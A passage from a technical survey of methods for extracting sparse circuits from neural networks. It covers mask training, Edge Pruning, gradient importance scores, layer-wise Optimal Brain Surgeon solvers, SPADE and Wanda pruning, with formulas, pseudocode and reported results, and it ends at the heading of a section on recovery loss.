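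For each class, Wang, Hu and Su trained the gates for five passes through 2,000 images in batches of 64, or about 160 gradient steps. They drew new images of the other classes for each pass, and chose the gates with the lowest loss among those that kept no more than half of the channels. Because one set of gates has to work for 2,000 images, it can't exploit the peculiarities of a single image as easily as a per-image set can. They describe the subnetworks as highly compressed and comparable to the full model in performance, but they report neither the final sizes nor the accuracies, so we can't tell from their experiments how sparse a class-specific subnetwork can be.

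*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) applies class-specific channel gates to federated learning, in which several devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the weights. The method fits the gates to a frozen model for 300 steps, with a cross-entropy loss and a penalty of 0.01 on the number of active channels. It then measures accuracy on the class twice, once with only the selected channels active and once with only those channels removed. High accuracy in the first test is weak evidence on its own, because a subnetwork that predicts that class for every image would also pass.

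### Training a mask of zeros and ones

A binary mask avoids explicit rescaling but is harder to train. The usual approach gives each node *i* an adjustable number *m*<sub>i</sub>, called a mask logit, and keeps the node if *m*<sub>i</sub> is above zero. Raising *m*<sub>i</sub> from 0.30 to 0.31, for example, keeps the node on, so the loss doesn't change. The mask value jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat on both sides, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies by this derivative, so every mask logit gets a gradient of zero and training can't update it.

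The straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013, gets round this by treating the two directions of the computation differently. The forward pass uses the hard zeros and ones. The backward pass pretends that the step was a straight line with a slope of 1, so the gradient passes through. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use a close relative for language models trained on computer code. They replace the missing derivative by the slope of a sigmoid, which is steepest at the threshold. Zhang adopts their method for the vision transformer, where the loss is

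$$\mathrm{CE}(m) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(m_i)$$

CE is the cross-entropy between the masked model's output for one class and the full model's decision. The sum of sigmoids is a smooth approximation of the number of nodes kept, which is a step function and so, like the mask, has zero gradient almost everywhere.

Writing *k*<sub>i</sub> for the zero or one that the forward pass uses, and σ′ for the slope of the sigmoid, the gradient that training uses is

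$$\sigma'(m_i)\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial k_i} + \lambda\right)$$

The slope multiplies both terms, so λ acts as a penalty per node. Gradient descent raises a node's mask logit only if switching the node on would lower the cross-entropy by more than λ, as estimated from the local slope. With Zhang's λ of 0.00004, keeping all 74,160 nodes of the vision transformer would add a penalty of about 3 nats, while guessing yes or no at random gives a cross-entropy of only 0.69 nats, so the search has to drop most of the nodes.

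In pseudocode, one search looks like this:

```
freeze all weights of the network f
m = random numbers near 0.5, one per node     # every node starts switched on

for each batch of images x, in shuffled order:
    target = does f predict class c for x?    # the full model's own decision
    k      = 1 where m > 0, else 0            # hard mask in the forward pass
    loss   = CE(f(x; k), target)
    slope  = sigmoid(m) * (1 - sigmoid(m))    # stand-in for the step's slope
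    grad   = slope * (d loss / d k + lambda)
    m      = optimiser_step(m, grad)
    m      = clip(m, -1, 1)

return 1 where m > 0, else 0
```

Clipping the mask logits between −1 and 1 keeps the slope between 0.20 and 0.25, so a node that has been off for a long time still receives a usable gradient and can return. The loss has a gradient for a node that is off because Zhang replaces the node's activation with its average. This gradient estimates the effect of restoring the real activation. The estimate is biased because the gradient at the current mask may poorly predict the effect of switching the node fully on.

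With this method, Zhang's circuits for the unpruned model agreed with the model's decisions at a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. After being trimmed to an average kappa of 0.69, they had a node sparsity of 85.0%. Across models, the trained circuits agreed with their models on 89 to 90% of evaluation images, while random circuits of the same size agreed on at most 68%.

Binary masks can still rescale the remaining activations indirectly in networks with normalisation layers. A transformer's LayerNorm divides its inputs by their standard deviation, so if removing nodes halves the standard deviation, LayerNorm doubles everything that remains, much as a gate of 2 would. Zhang prevents this by making each LayerNorm divide by at least as much as it does in the full model. When Zhang lifted this limit for the finished circuits, the kappa of the unpruned model's circuits fell from 0.78 to 0.63.

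### Random gates with a smooth size penalty

Louizos and colleagues solve the gradient problem by making the gates random during training. They sample each gate from what they named the hard-concrete distribution. A number *u*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, supplies the randomness, and log α is the adjustable number for that gate:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

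The sigmoid gives a value between 0 and 1. The second formula stretches this range to −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many samples are exactly 0 or exactly 1. With β = 2/3, a gate with log α = 0 is exactly 0 in 17% of samples, exactly 1 in another 17%, and between the two in the rest. Raising log α to 3 makes the gate exactly 1 in 80% of samples and exactly 0 in only 1%.

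Samples between 0 and 1 carry an ordinary gradient, so training needs no substitute slope. The size penalty becomes smooth as well. Although the number of non-zero gates jumps, the probability that a gate is non-zero changes gradually:

$$P(z > 0) = \sigma\big(\log\alpha + \beta \log 11\big)$$

Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of parts kept, the expected L0 norm of the gates. Unlike an L1 penalty, this sum doesn't depend directly on the size of a gate that is already on. After training, each gate must take a fixed value, and a strict mask requires rounding any values between 0 and 1.

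There is little evidence on which approach works better. Gao and colleagues tried the smooth L0 method for extracting circuits and found that it did no better than their step-function masks, but they give no figures for the comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues built a successful method on hard-concrete gates but did not try step-function masks.

### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, masks the connections in a language model instead of its nodes. In a transformer, each attention head and each MLP (a small fully connected network inside a layer) adds its output to a running total, and later components read that total. An edge from component *j* to component *i* is the part of *i*'s input that comes from *j*. Edge Pruning gives every edge its own mask value *z*<sub>ji</sub>, which blends *j*'s output *y*<sub>j</sub> on the real input with its output *ỹ*<sub>j</sub> on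 the altered one:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} \big[\, z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j \,\big]\Big)$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the component's own computation, and the sum covers all the components before it. Each component can receive a different combination of the earlier outputs, so Edge Pruning has to store them all separately instead of keeping a single running total. This takes considerable memory.

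The loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit, plus a term that pushes the sparsity *s* towards a target *t*:

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Bhaskar and colleagues train λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> by gradient ascent alongside the masks, so the penalty grows while the circuit is too large. They raise the target sparsity gradually from zero, often to a value above the maximum possible sparsity of 1, because runs tend to settle slightly below the target. High sparsity was hard to reach with edge masks alone, so they added a second mask that can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

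"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compared Edge Pruning with two earlier methods on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, whose task was to complete sentences about two people with the right name. Using 200 examples and removing 96.6% of the edges, Edge Pruning found a circuit with a KL divergence of 0.25 nats from the full model in 46 minutes. ACDC, which tests the removal of edges one by one, reached 0.92 nats in over five hours. EAP, which estimates the importance of all edges from gradients, took only 21 seconds but reached 3.47 nats. Edge Pruning also exactly recovered the known circuits of two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from written programs. One of these required carefully chosen learning rates and 6,000 steps, and a researcher studying an ordinary model has no known circuit to check the settings against.

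The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on nested true-or-false expressions. With instructions in the prompt, the circuit kept 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges (99.97% sparsity), and accuracy fell from 82.00% to 79.25%. With worked examples in the prompt, it kept 1,464 edges (99.96% sparsity), and accuracy fell from 89.25% to 87.25%. The circuits gave the full model's answer on 90.00% and 91.25% of test items, respectively, so more answers changed than the drops in accuracy suggest. Two networks can also easily agree by chance on true-or-false questions.

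Edge Pruning's sparsities above 99.96% count connections between whole components, not weights, so they aren't directly comparable to the 86% of Distillation Guided Routing. Edge Pruning removes nothing inside a component. Each MLP in CodeLlama-13B has about 212 million weights, and a single edge into it brings all of them into the circuit. The edge count is the number of connections to trace, and even 1,041 was too many for Bhaskar and colleagues, who examined only a small region of the circuit by hand.

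### Setting the penalty and the seeds

λ controls the tradeoff between the subnetwork's size and its fidelity, so the right value depends on how much fidelity is required. A sensible procedure is to start with a λ low enough that the subnetwork agrees with the full network on almost every input, then double it until agreement on held-out images falls below the required level. Held-out images are needed because a mask has many free entries and can overfit. Bhaskar and colleagues kept separate training, validation and test sets, noting that earlier work had evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them.

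Training a new mask for each λ works better than shrinking an existing one. Zhang extracted circuits for 20 classes at three values of the penalty λ. For the unpruned model, node sparsity rose from 79.4% to 84.9% and then 92.5% as λ doubled from 0.00002 to 0.00004 and again to 0.00008. Zhang also trimmed the circuits from the middle λ, dropping the nodes with the lowest mask logits until their kappa matched that of the circuits from the highest λ. In the 18 classes where this was possible, the trimmed circuits kept 7.3 percentage points more of the model's nodes. A search at one λ can therefore return a circuit far larger than necessary, so its size shouldn't be taken as the minimum the decision requires.

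Other settings also affect the circuit's size. Gao and colleagues retuned the penalty, the learning rate and several other settings for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each. The early runs were generally poor, but the later ones were much better. The size at the end of training could still be far from the size needed for their target loss, so they searched for the right cut-off afterwards. This much tuning makes sense when the goal is to find the smallest circuit. Zhang, who wanted to compare models, used one λ for all of them and then trimmed the circuits to equal kappa. This treats the models alike but may favour the unpruned one, because Zhang had tuned the settings on it.

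The random seed can affect which mask training finds, because many masks can be about equally good. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 Small with 12 seeds for each of three tasks. Within a task, the circuits had nearly the same sparsity and KL divergence but different edges. For most pairs, the ratio of edges in both circuits to edges in at least one was between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.5, two circuits of equal size share two-thirds of their edges. Random circuits this sparse would have a ratio below 0.02, so the method's choice of edges is partly stable, but many edges vary from run to run.

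Changing only the starting values may understate how much the learned masks vary between runs. Zhang's mask logits start around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so changing the seed barely changes the starting point. Even two identical runs disagreed on whether to keep about 3% of the nodes, because of small numerical differences on the graphics processor. If each circuit keeps 16% of the nodes, roughly one in eleven of the nodes in each circuit is missing from the other.

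The order of the images had a larger effect. When Zhang showed all the images of the class before the others, the unpruned model's circuits were smaller and less faithful than with shuffled images. The apparent difference in size between these circuits and those of a model pruned to 90% weight sparsity grew from 1.46 to 6.1 percentage points. Repeated searches should therefore vary the image order and, where possible, the sample of images, as well as the seed. The share of runs in which each part survives is more informative than any single mask, since a channel that appears in every run is a much better candidate for study than one that appears in a third of them.

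## Extracting a subnetwork by importance scores or layer by layer

Training a mask takes many gradient steps for every subnetwork, and the mask's size depends on settings that take time to tune. To avoid training one, we can either estimate how much each part of the network contributes to a chosen output and keep the parts with the highest estimates, or go through the network layer by layer and find sparse weights that reproduce what each layer originally computed.

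### First-order importance scores

The direct way to measure a channel's importance is to switch it off and run the network again. For a network with 10,000 parts, that takes 10,000 runs per image. A first-order score estimates all these effects from one forward and one backward pass. Let *f* be the output we want to preserve, such as one class's logit, and *a* the activation of one part. If *f* were a straight line in *a*, we could read the effect of setting *a* to zero from the slope:

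$$f(a = 0) \;\approx\; f(a) - a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, and the score is the size of the predicted change:

$$S = \left|\,a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\right|$$

A channel with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1, while one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0 scores 0. If ablation replaces the activation with its average *ā* instead of zero, the same reasoning gives a score of |(*a* − *ā*) ∂*f*/∂*a*|.

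The score also equals the size of the gradient of *f* with respect to a mask entry that multiplies *a*, taken when that entry is 1. Mask training therefore starts from similar information, but it recomputes the gradients as parts switch off, while a single ranking uses only the intact network's gradients.

That makes a difference when parts matter only jointly. Suppose channels A and B both have an activation of 0.9, and the output is

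$$f = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b)$$

| Channels kept | Output | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.9 | removed | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | removed | removed |

In the intact network, a small change to either channel A or channel B has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Pruning by rank would therefore remove A and B first, although together they produce the whole output. If the scores are recomputed after A is removed, B scores 0.9, which equals the damage that removing it would do.

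Scores can also be too high. If one channel adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, each gets a score of 5, although removing both leaves the logit unchanged.

### Circuits that preserve one feature

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used such scores to find the parts of a network that compute a single filter's activations. They removed kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one input channel to one output channel. The remaining kernels kept their original weights, so the result is a part of the original network.

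They compared three gradient-based scores. ActGrad applies the formula above to a kernel's activations and averages over image positions. SNIP multiplies each weight, instead of each activation, by its gradient. FORCE recomputes the SNIP scores over ten rounds, removing more kernels each time, which should help with joint effects like the one in the table. As baselines, they removed kernels at random or scored each kernel by the average size of its weights.

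Hamblin and colleagues ran their tests on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and a version of AlexNet that they had fine-tuned with a penalty pushing whole kernels towards zero. In each network they picked 60 filters from the third convolutional layer onwards, scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet images, and extracted circuits at 13 sparsities from 1% to 99.9%. These sparsities count only kernels with a path to the chosen filter. The researchers measured fidelity as the absolute correlation between the filter's activations in the full network and in the circuit, on the same 2,000 images.

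All three gradient scores beat weight size, and they performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places. Rescoring therefore brought no clear benefit. Hamblin and colleagues suggest this is because each round of FORCE estimates the change relative to the already pruned network rather than the original, so the circuit can drift away from the original feature.

They then used ActGrad to extract circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the version with the penalty, every filter kept a correlation above 0.99 at up to about 50% sparsity. The penalty had already brought 37 to 46% of the kernels in those layers close to zero, which makes this result less impressive. From about 80% sparsity, the filters varied more and more in how well they were preserved, and a few remained well preserved even at 99.9%. For one filter in AlexNet's third layer,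 a circuit with 13 of the 12,864 preceding kernels produced activations highly correlated with the original ones. The strongest connections in that circuit respond to a magenta dot right of centre.

Correlation is a loose measure of fidelity. A circuit whose activations are all half the original size still has a correlation of 1 with the original. Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit whose activations all have the opposite sign also scores 1. Rescaling would recover the original values, but without it, the later layers of the full network could produce a different answer from the circuit's activations.

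Ranking all the kernels in one list can also disconnect the circuit, because the scores don't guarantee an unbroken path from the image to the filter. In the AlexNet with the penalty, 5.7% of circuits had no such path at 99% sparsity, 29.8% at 99.5% and 80.7% at 99.9%. Differences in typical score size between layers also affect which kernels are kept. At 90% sparsity, the circuits kept almost every kernel in the first layer, but only about 35 to 60% of them when Hamblin and colleagues first rescaled the scores within each layer. The rescaling improved fidelity for some filters and reduced it for others.

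The choice of scoring images determines what the circuit preserves. One filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders. Scoring on the terriers alone gave a circuit that, at some sparsities, still responded to terriers but had lost much of its response to cylinders. Scoring on the cylinders alone had the opposite effect. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues split the mixed images at random into two halves and scored on each. The two circuits overlapped heavily, and each preserved the filter's response to the images in the other half.

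### Circuits for ImageNet categories

*Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks* (Andrade and Konkle, 2025) extended the method from single filters to AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one per ImageNet category. Andrade and Konkle scored each weight by the product of the activation it passes on and the gradient of the category's output, averaged over images. Four images per category were enough for a stable ranking.

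To test a circuit, they let it supply the output for its own category while the full network supplied the other 999. Their measure, circuit substitution accuracy, is the rate at which the network then correctly predicts that category, minus the rate at which it wrongly predicts it for other images. This test is harder than deciding in isolation whether an image belongs to the category, because the circuit's output has to compete with the original outputs for every other category.

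For each category, Andrade and Konkle gradually increased the sparsity, first in the fully connected layers and then in the convolutional ones, and stopped when this accuracy fell below a threshold. Pruning can shift a unit's output up or down on all images, so at each step they also trained a single bias on the circuit's output to maximise the accuracy, keeping the surviving weights fixed. On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network.

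They report an average sparsity of 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. They don't define sparsity. Their sweep over "increasing" sparsities suggests they mean the share of weights removed, but Hamblin and colleagues, whose method they extend, use the word for the share kept. Either way, roughly half of the weights remain on average.

Circuits were much smaller in other versions of the project. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, needed a median of 5.0% of connections to reach 85% of the unpruned accuracy. The lower threshold and the use of a median instead of a mean may not fully explain such a large gap. Accuracy at first rose with pruning, peaking at a median of 188% of the unpruned value with a median of 13.3% of connections left.

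They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. The ranking may also contribute, because if the scores keep their signs, removing the lowest ones first removes the connections that most strongly suppress the category. A trained bias can raise accuracy too, so a fair baseline would tune the unpruned unit's bias in the same way. Whatever the cause, a circuit that detects its category nearly twice as well as the original unit does not preserve that unit's output.

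Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, rank positive and negative connections separately so that pruning keeps both kinds. They use the loss from further pruning to decide how much to remove from each layer. Their circuits kept 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the unpruned network. The circuits kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, which is the first fully connected layer. About 96% of AlexNet's weights are in its fully connected layers, so the 6% figure gives little indication of how sparse the convolutional layers can be.

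### When to use scores

Scores are the better choice when we need many subnetworks or want to compare many sparsities. A single ranking gives a circuit of every size, with no penalty to tune, and a study of 1,000 categories becomes feasible. Scores are less suitable for finding the smallest circuit with a given fidelity. In the GPT-2 Small comparison in the previous section, gradient-based scoring was far faster than Edge Pruning, but its circuit matched the full model's output much less closely. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses node scores from plain gradients as the naive baseline for its own method, which corrects the gradients and scores edges.

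A ranking also depends on the images used to compute it, and it can be repeated quickly enough to check how much. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) rerun the scoring on many random subsets of the images and keep a part only if nearly every run selects it. This gives a statistical guarantee that small changes to the image set won't alter the decisions on which the runs agreed. By their formula, if each run drops each image with a probability of 0.9 and more than 95% of runs must agree on a decision, the guarantee covers up to five added, deleted or replaced images.

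In tests on ImageNet classifiers with shifted sets of images, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary top-ranked circuits and used up to 41% fewer neurons. However, a part can be stable without belonging to the concept. If every photograph of a crocodile includes water, a water detector will remain in the circuit on every run.

### Reconstructing one layer at a time

The layer-by-layer route doesn't estimate effects on the final output at all. Run the full network on a set of images and record the inputs *X* to a layer with weights *W*, along with its outputs *Y* = *WX*. Then look for sparse weights *W*′ that give nearly the same outputs from the same inputs:

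$$\min_{W'} \; \lVert W'X - Y \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to at most } k \text{ non-zero weights}$$

Convolutional layers also fit this form once their inputs are rearranged into columns. The best values for the surviving weights usually differ from their original values, so the method refits those weights after removing the others.

The standard solvers build on Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method from the early 1990s that also accounts for interactions between weights. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) applied it layer by layer to networks including AlexNet and VGG-16. Each row of *W* contains the weights into one output unit, and the solver can treat every row separately. With **H** = 2*XX*<sup>T</sup>, which records how strongly the inputs vary together, removing weight *w*<sub>q</sub> from a row adds the error *L*<sub>q</sub> and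 calls for the change *δw* to the row's weights. *OBS-Diff* (2025) gives the formulas:

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[\mathbf{H}^{-1}]_{qq}}, \qquad \delta w = -\frac{w_q}{[\mathbf{H}^{-1}]_{qq}}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}_{:,q}$$

Suppose a unit adds two inputs, each with a weight of 1. Both inputs have a mean square of 1, and the mean of their product is 0.9. Deleting the first weight without changing the second gives a mean squared error of 1. The update also raises the second weight from 1 to 1.9, which cuts the error to 0.19 because 0.9 times the second input approximates the first.

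Refitting accounts for the overlap between the inputs, which scoring each weight separately would miss. But the original unit used both inputs equally, while the new one uses only the second, with a weight that the trained network never had. The outputs nearly match, yet anyone who reads the sparse layer as a description of the original would wrongly conclude that the first input doesn't matter.

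Frantar and Alistarh's solver, OBC, removes the weight with the smallest *L*<sub>q</sub>, updates the others and repeats. As they explain in *Optimal Brain Compression* (2022), the formulas are exact for this problem because the squared error is quadratic and starts at zero. Each step therefore makes the best single removal, but repeating it isn't guaranteed to find the best set of weights to remove. Their later solver, SparseGPT, fixes the order of removal in advance, so updating **H**<sup>−1</sup> takes much less computation, but the fit is less accurate.

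### SPADE

Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023), in *SPADE*, used these solvers to prune a classifier for one image at a time. They wanted to improve existing interpretation methods, which struggle when a neuron responds to several unrelated things. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the image by random cropping, changing colours or masking out areas.
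2. Run all the copies through the full network and record every layer's inputs and outputs.
3. For each layer, find sparse weights that reproduce its recorded outputs from its recorded inputs.
4. Apply an interpretation method, such as a saliency map, to the sparse network. (A saliency map scores each pixel by its importance for the prediction.)

The copies make the result less dependent on details of one photograph. The solver also needs them because **H** is invertible only if the inputs vary in enough directions. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 inputs, and one image supplies only one column of *X*.

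Processing one image on ResNet-50 takes about 16 minutes with OBC. FastSPADE, which uses SparseGPT instead, takes about 23 seconds, or 3 seconds per image in batches of 25.

#### How errors accumulate

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues fit all the layers in parallel, each on inputs from the full network. In the finished sparse network, however, a layer receives inputs from other pruned layers. If *ε*<sub>ℓ</sub> is layer ℓ's error on the original inputs and *e*<sub>ℓ</sub> its error in the sparse network, then with ReLU or no function between layers

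$$e_\ell \;\le\; \varepsilon_\ell + \lVert W'_\ell \rVert \, e_{\ell-1}$$

where ‖*W*′<sub>ℓ</sub>‖ is the most that the layer can stretch a vector. Later layers can therefore magnify an early error. If each could stretch it by a factor of 1.5, an error in the first of ten layers might arrive 38 times as large. This is a worst case, since errors also cancel and ReLU discards some of them, but a good fit in every layer doesn't guarantee the right final answer.

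Sequential pruning fits each layer to inputs from the already sparse layers before it, so later layers can correct earlier errors. This didn't improve FastSPADE's average score for locating a known cause of the prediction, which was 93.2% with sequential pruning and 94.3% with parallel pruning. A trained mask is still better when the final output has to match closely, because its loss compares final outputs directly. Layer-by-layer fitting is more useful for keeping intermediate activations close to the originals.

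#### Choosing the layer sparsities

The solver needs a target sparsity for every layer. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used about 100 examples to choose one set of targets for each interpretation method, which they then used for all images. Working backward from the last layer, they tried sparsities between 0 and 99% for each layer and kept the one that gave the most accurate saliency maps. Because they chose the targets for saliency map accuracy, the targets don't show how much of the network can be removed before its output changes.

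Most of the benefit came from pruning late layers. ResNet-50 groups its 16 blocks into four stages, and pruning only the last stage to 99% raised the average score from 90.3% to 95.6%. Pruning only the first, second or third stage to 99% lowered the score to 68.1%, 62.8% or 57.4%, respectively. Accumulated error can't be the whole explanation, since the first stage has the most layers after it, but pruning it lowered the score the least of these three.

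#### Tests on saliency maps

Saliency maps are hard to evaluate because nobody knows which pixels a classifier really used. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning ResNet-50 so that an emoji pasted onto a photograph changed the predicted class. They then kept only the test images that the network classified correctly without the emoji but misclassified with it. A good map should rank the emoji's pixels highest. Maps are scored by AUC, the chance that a random pixel from the emoji ranks above a random pixel from elsewhere, so guessing gives 50%.

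Across ten saliency methods and 111 images, the average AUC was 91.01% on the full network, 96.55% with SPADE and 94.34% with FastSPADE. SPADE improved all ten methods, by nearly 10 points for the gradient multiplied by the input but only 0.34 for Guided Grad-CAM, which already scored 98.03%. With layer sparsities tuned on ImageNet, SPADE also raised the average by 8.10 points on celebrity faces and 11.79 on food photographs, although one method, LIME, lost 13 points on the faces.

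A control on 100 images tested whether the pruning has to use the image under study:

| Images used for pruning | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None (full network) | 90.1% |
| Copies of the image itself | 95.6% |
| Copies of another image with the same emoji | 69.7% |
| Copies of another image of the same class | 58.3% |
| Copies of a random ImageNet image | 59.3% |
| 10,240 random ImageNet images | 56.0% |

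Pruning for the wrong image removes connections needed for the right one and leaves the maps' accuracy close to chance, so sparsity alone doesn't make the maps more accurate.

Because an emoji is an unusually compact cause of a prediction, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues also tested FastSPADE on ordinary photographs. They ranked the pixels using the sparse network, then added them to a blank image in that order and measured the full network's confidence in its prediction. With FastSPADE, the average score rose from 44.18% to 47.20%. When they instead deleted pixels from the photograph, a test in which lower scores are better, the average fell from 10.62% to 9.82%.

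These gains are smaller and less even. Occlusion alone accounts for more than half of the average improvement in the first test. LIME, by far the best method on the full network, dropped from 73.19% to 65.42% with pruning. Anyone free to choose the saliency method would have done better in that test using LIME without pruning.

#### Tests on neuron visualisations

A neuron visualisation is a synthetic image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. It normally doesn't depend on any particular photograph, so if several different things activate the neuron, the image may be a confusing mixture of them. In one example, ResNet-50 misclassified photographs of a matchstick and a spotlight as "lighter". The full network's visualisation for that class didn't explain either mistake, but after SPADE, the visualisations showed a match head for the matchstick photograph and a flame for the spotlight photograph.

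Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested whether such images help people, using 100 photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified. For each photograph, they applied the saliency method Score-CAM to the full network to find one region supporting the correct class and another supporting the predicted class. Volunteers saw an unlabelled visualisation of the neuron for one of the two classes and chose which region activated it. Half of the possible tasks used SPADE, which here pruned only the last stage of the network, to 99% sparsity.

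Across 746 answers, 24 volunteers chose Score-CAM's region 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it. Much of the gain came from a drop in undecided answers, from 22.9% to 12.6%. Among decided answers, agreement rose from 73.6% to 79.9%. Because the regions came from the full network, the result suggests that the sparse network's visualisations give some information about the original. However, the result is only as reliable as Score-CAM's estimate of what the network used.

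## Pruning a whole classifier and retraining it to match the original

The solvers in the previous section fit each layer separately, so small errors can build up across layers. When one sparse network must handle every image and class, researchers usually prune the whole classifier, then correct those errors by training all the remaining weights together, with the unpruned network as the teacher and the pruned copy as the student.

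### Choosing the weights to remove

The simplest score for a weight is its magnitude, |*w*|. It needs no data, but it ignores the size of the weight's input. A weight of 0.2 on an input of 50 adds far more to the sum than a weight of 0.9 on an input near zero. Wanda therefore multiplies the magnitude by the norm of the input, which is the square root of its summed squares over a set of calibration images:

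$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here *W*<sub>ij</sub> connects input *j* to output unit *i*. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output unit and removes the same share from every unit. In the following example, it removes two of the four weights from each of two units.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the input | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
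| Unit A, weight | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Unit A, Wanda score | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Unit B, weight | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Unit B, Wanda score | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Magnitude pruning disconnects inputs 1 and 4 from both units. Wanda disconnects inputs 2 and 3 from unit A, the two that magnitude pruning keeps, and inputs 2 and 4 from unit B. If the product of any two inputs averages zero, the summed squared error in unit A's output is 2.0² + 1.6² = 6.56 after magnitude pruning and 0.9² + 1.2² = 2.25 after Wanda.

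Second-order scores estimate the damage from the curvature of the loss. Distillation gives a particular reason to want them. Before pruning, the student is identical to its teacher, so the KL divergence between them is zero, its lowest possible value, and its gradient is zero for every weight. A first-order score based on this loss would rank all weights equally. Only the next term of the Taylor series can tell them apart:

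$$\Delta L \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{q}\sum_{r} H_{qr}\, \delta w_q\, \delta w_r$$

*H* contains the second derivatives of the loss. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes more than 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> entries for ResNet-50, so practical methods approximate it. The Optimal Brain Surgeon solvers treat each layer separately, with **H** = 2*XX*<sup>T</sup>. Wanda amounts to a further simplification. If the products of different inputs average zero, **H** has zeros everywhere off its diagonal, and the solvers' formula for the error from removing one weight becomes

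$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[\mathbf{H}^{-1}]_{qq}} = w_q^2\, \lVert X_q \rVert^2$$

This is the square of Wanda's score, so it ranks the weights within a unit in the same order. Wanda's score does not account for the overlap between inputs, which lets the solvers reduce the error by refitting the remaining weights.

Retraining makes the choice of pruning score less important. Zhang pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer with 83.7% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, by magnitude and by Wanda, then trained the surviving weights on the labels. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

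| Weight sparsity | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 81.5% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Magnitude | 81.5% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 80.3% | 76.6% | 55.2% |

The two methods stayed within 0.3 percentage points of each other up to 80% sparsity, and Wanda was clearly better only at 90%. The same training without pruning gave 81.6% accuracy. The recovery training therefore accounts for essentially all of the lost accuracy up to 50% sparsity, and about 2.1 of the 3.3 points lost at 70%. The choice of calibration images hardly affected which weights Wanda pruned. At 70% sparsity, two different sets of images led to the same keep-or-prune decision for 98.8% of the weights.

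### Layer sparsities and the pruning schedule

Removing the same share from every layer is simple, but it treats a small early layer like a huge late one. Ranking all the network's weights in a single list lets the scores decide how much each layer loses, at the risk of nearly emptying a layer whose weights are all small. Other methods use a fixed formula. The Erdős–Rényi-kernel rule, or ERK, keeps a share of each convolutional layer proportional to

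$$\frac{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}} + k_w + k_h}{n_{\text{in}}\; n_{\text{out}}\; k_w\; k_h}$$

where *n*<sub>in</sub> and *n*<sub>out</sub> are the numbers of input and output channels, and *k*<sub>w</sub> and *k*<sub>h</sub> the width and height of the filters. With 3 by 3 filters, a layer with 64 channels on each side keeps about eight times as large a share of its weights as a layer with 512.

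Each layer's sparsity can matter more than which individual weights it keeps, at least in networks pruned before training. *Towards optimal sparse CNNs* (He, 2025) reports that several methods for choosing an untrained network's mask work about as well when the mask is shuffled within each layer.

Pruning can be done in a single cut or in stages, with training between cuts. A single cut relies on scores from the intact network, which become outdated as other weights are removed. Pruning in stages allows the scores to be recomputed after every cut, but each stage needs its own training run. If every stage removes 20% of the remaining weights, it takes 11 stages to pass 90% sparsity and 21 to pass 99%.

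### The recovery loss

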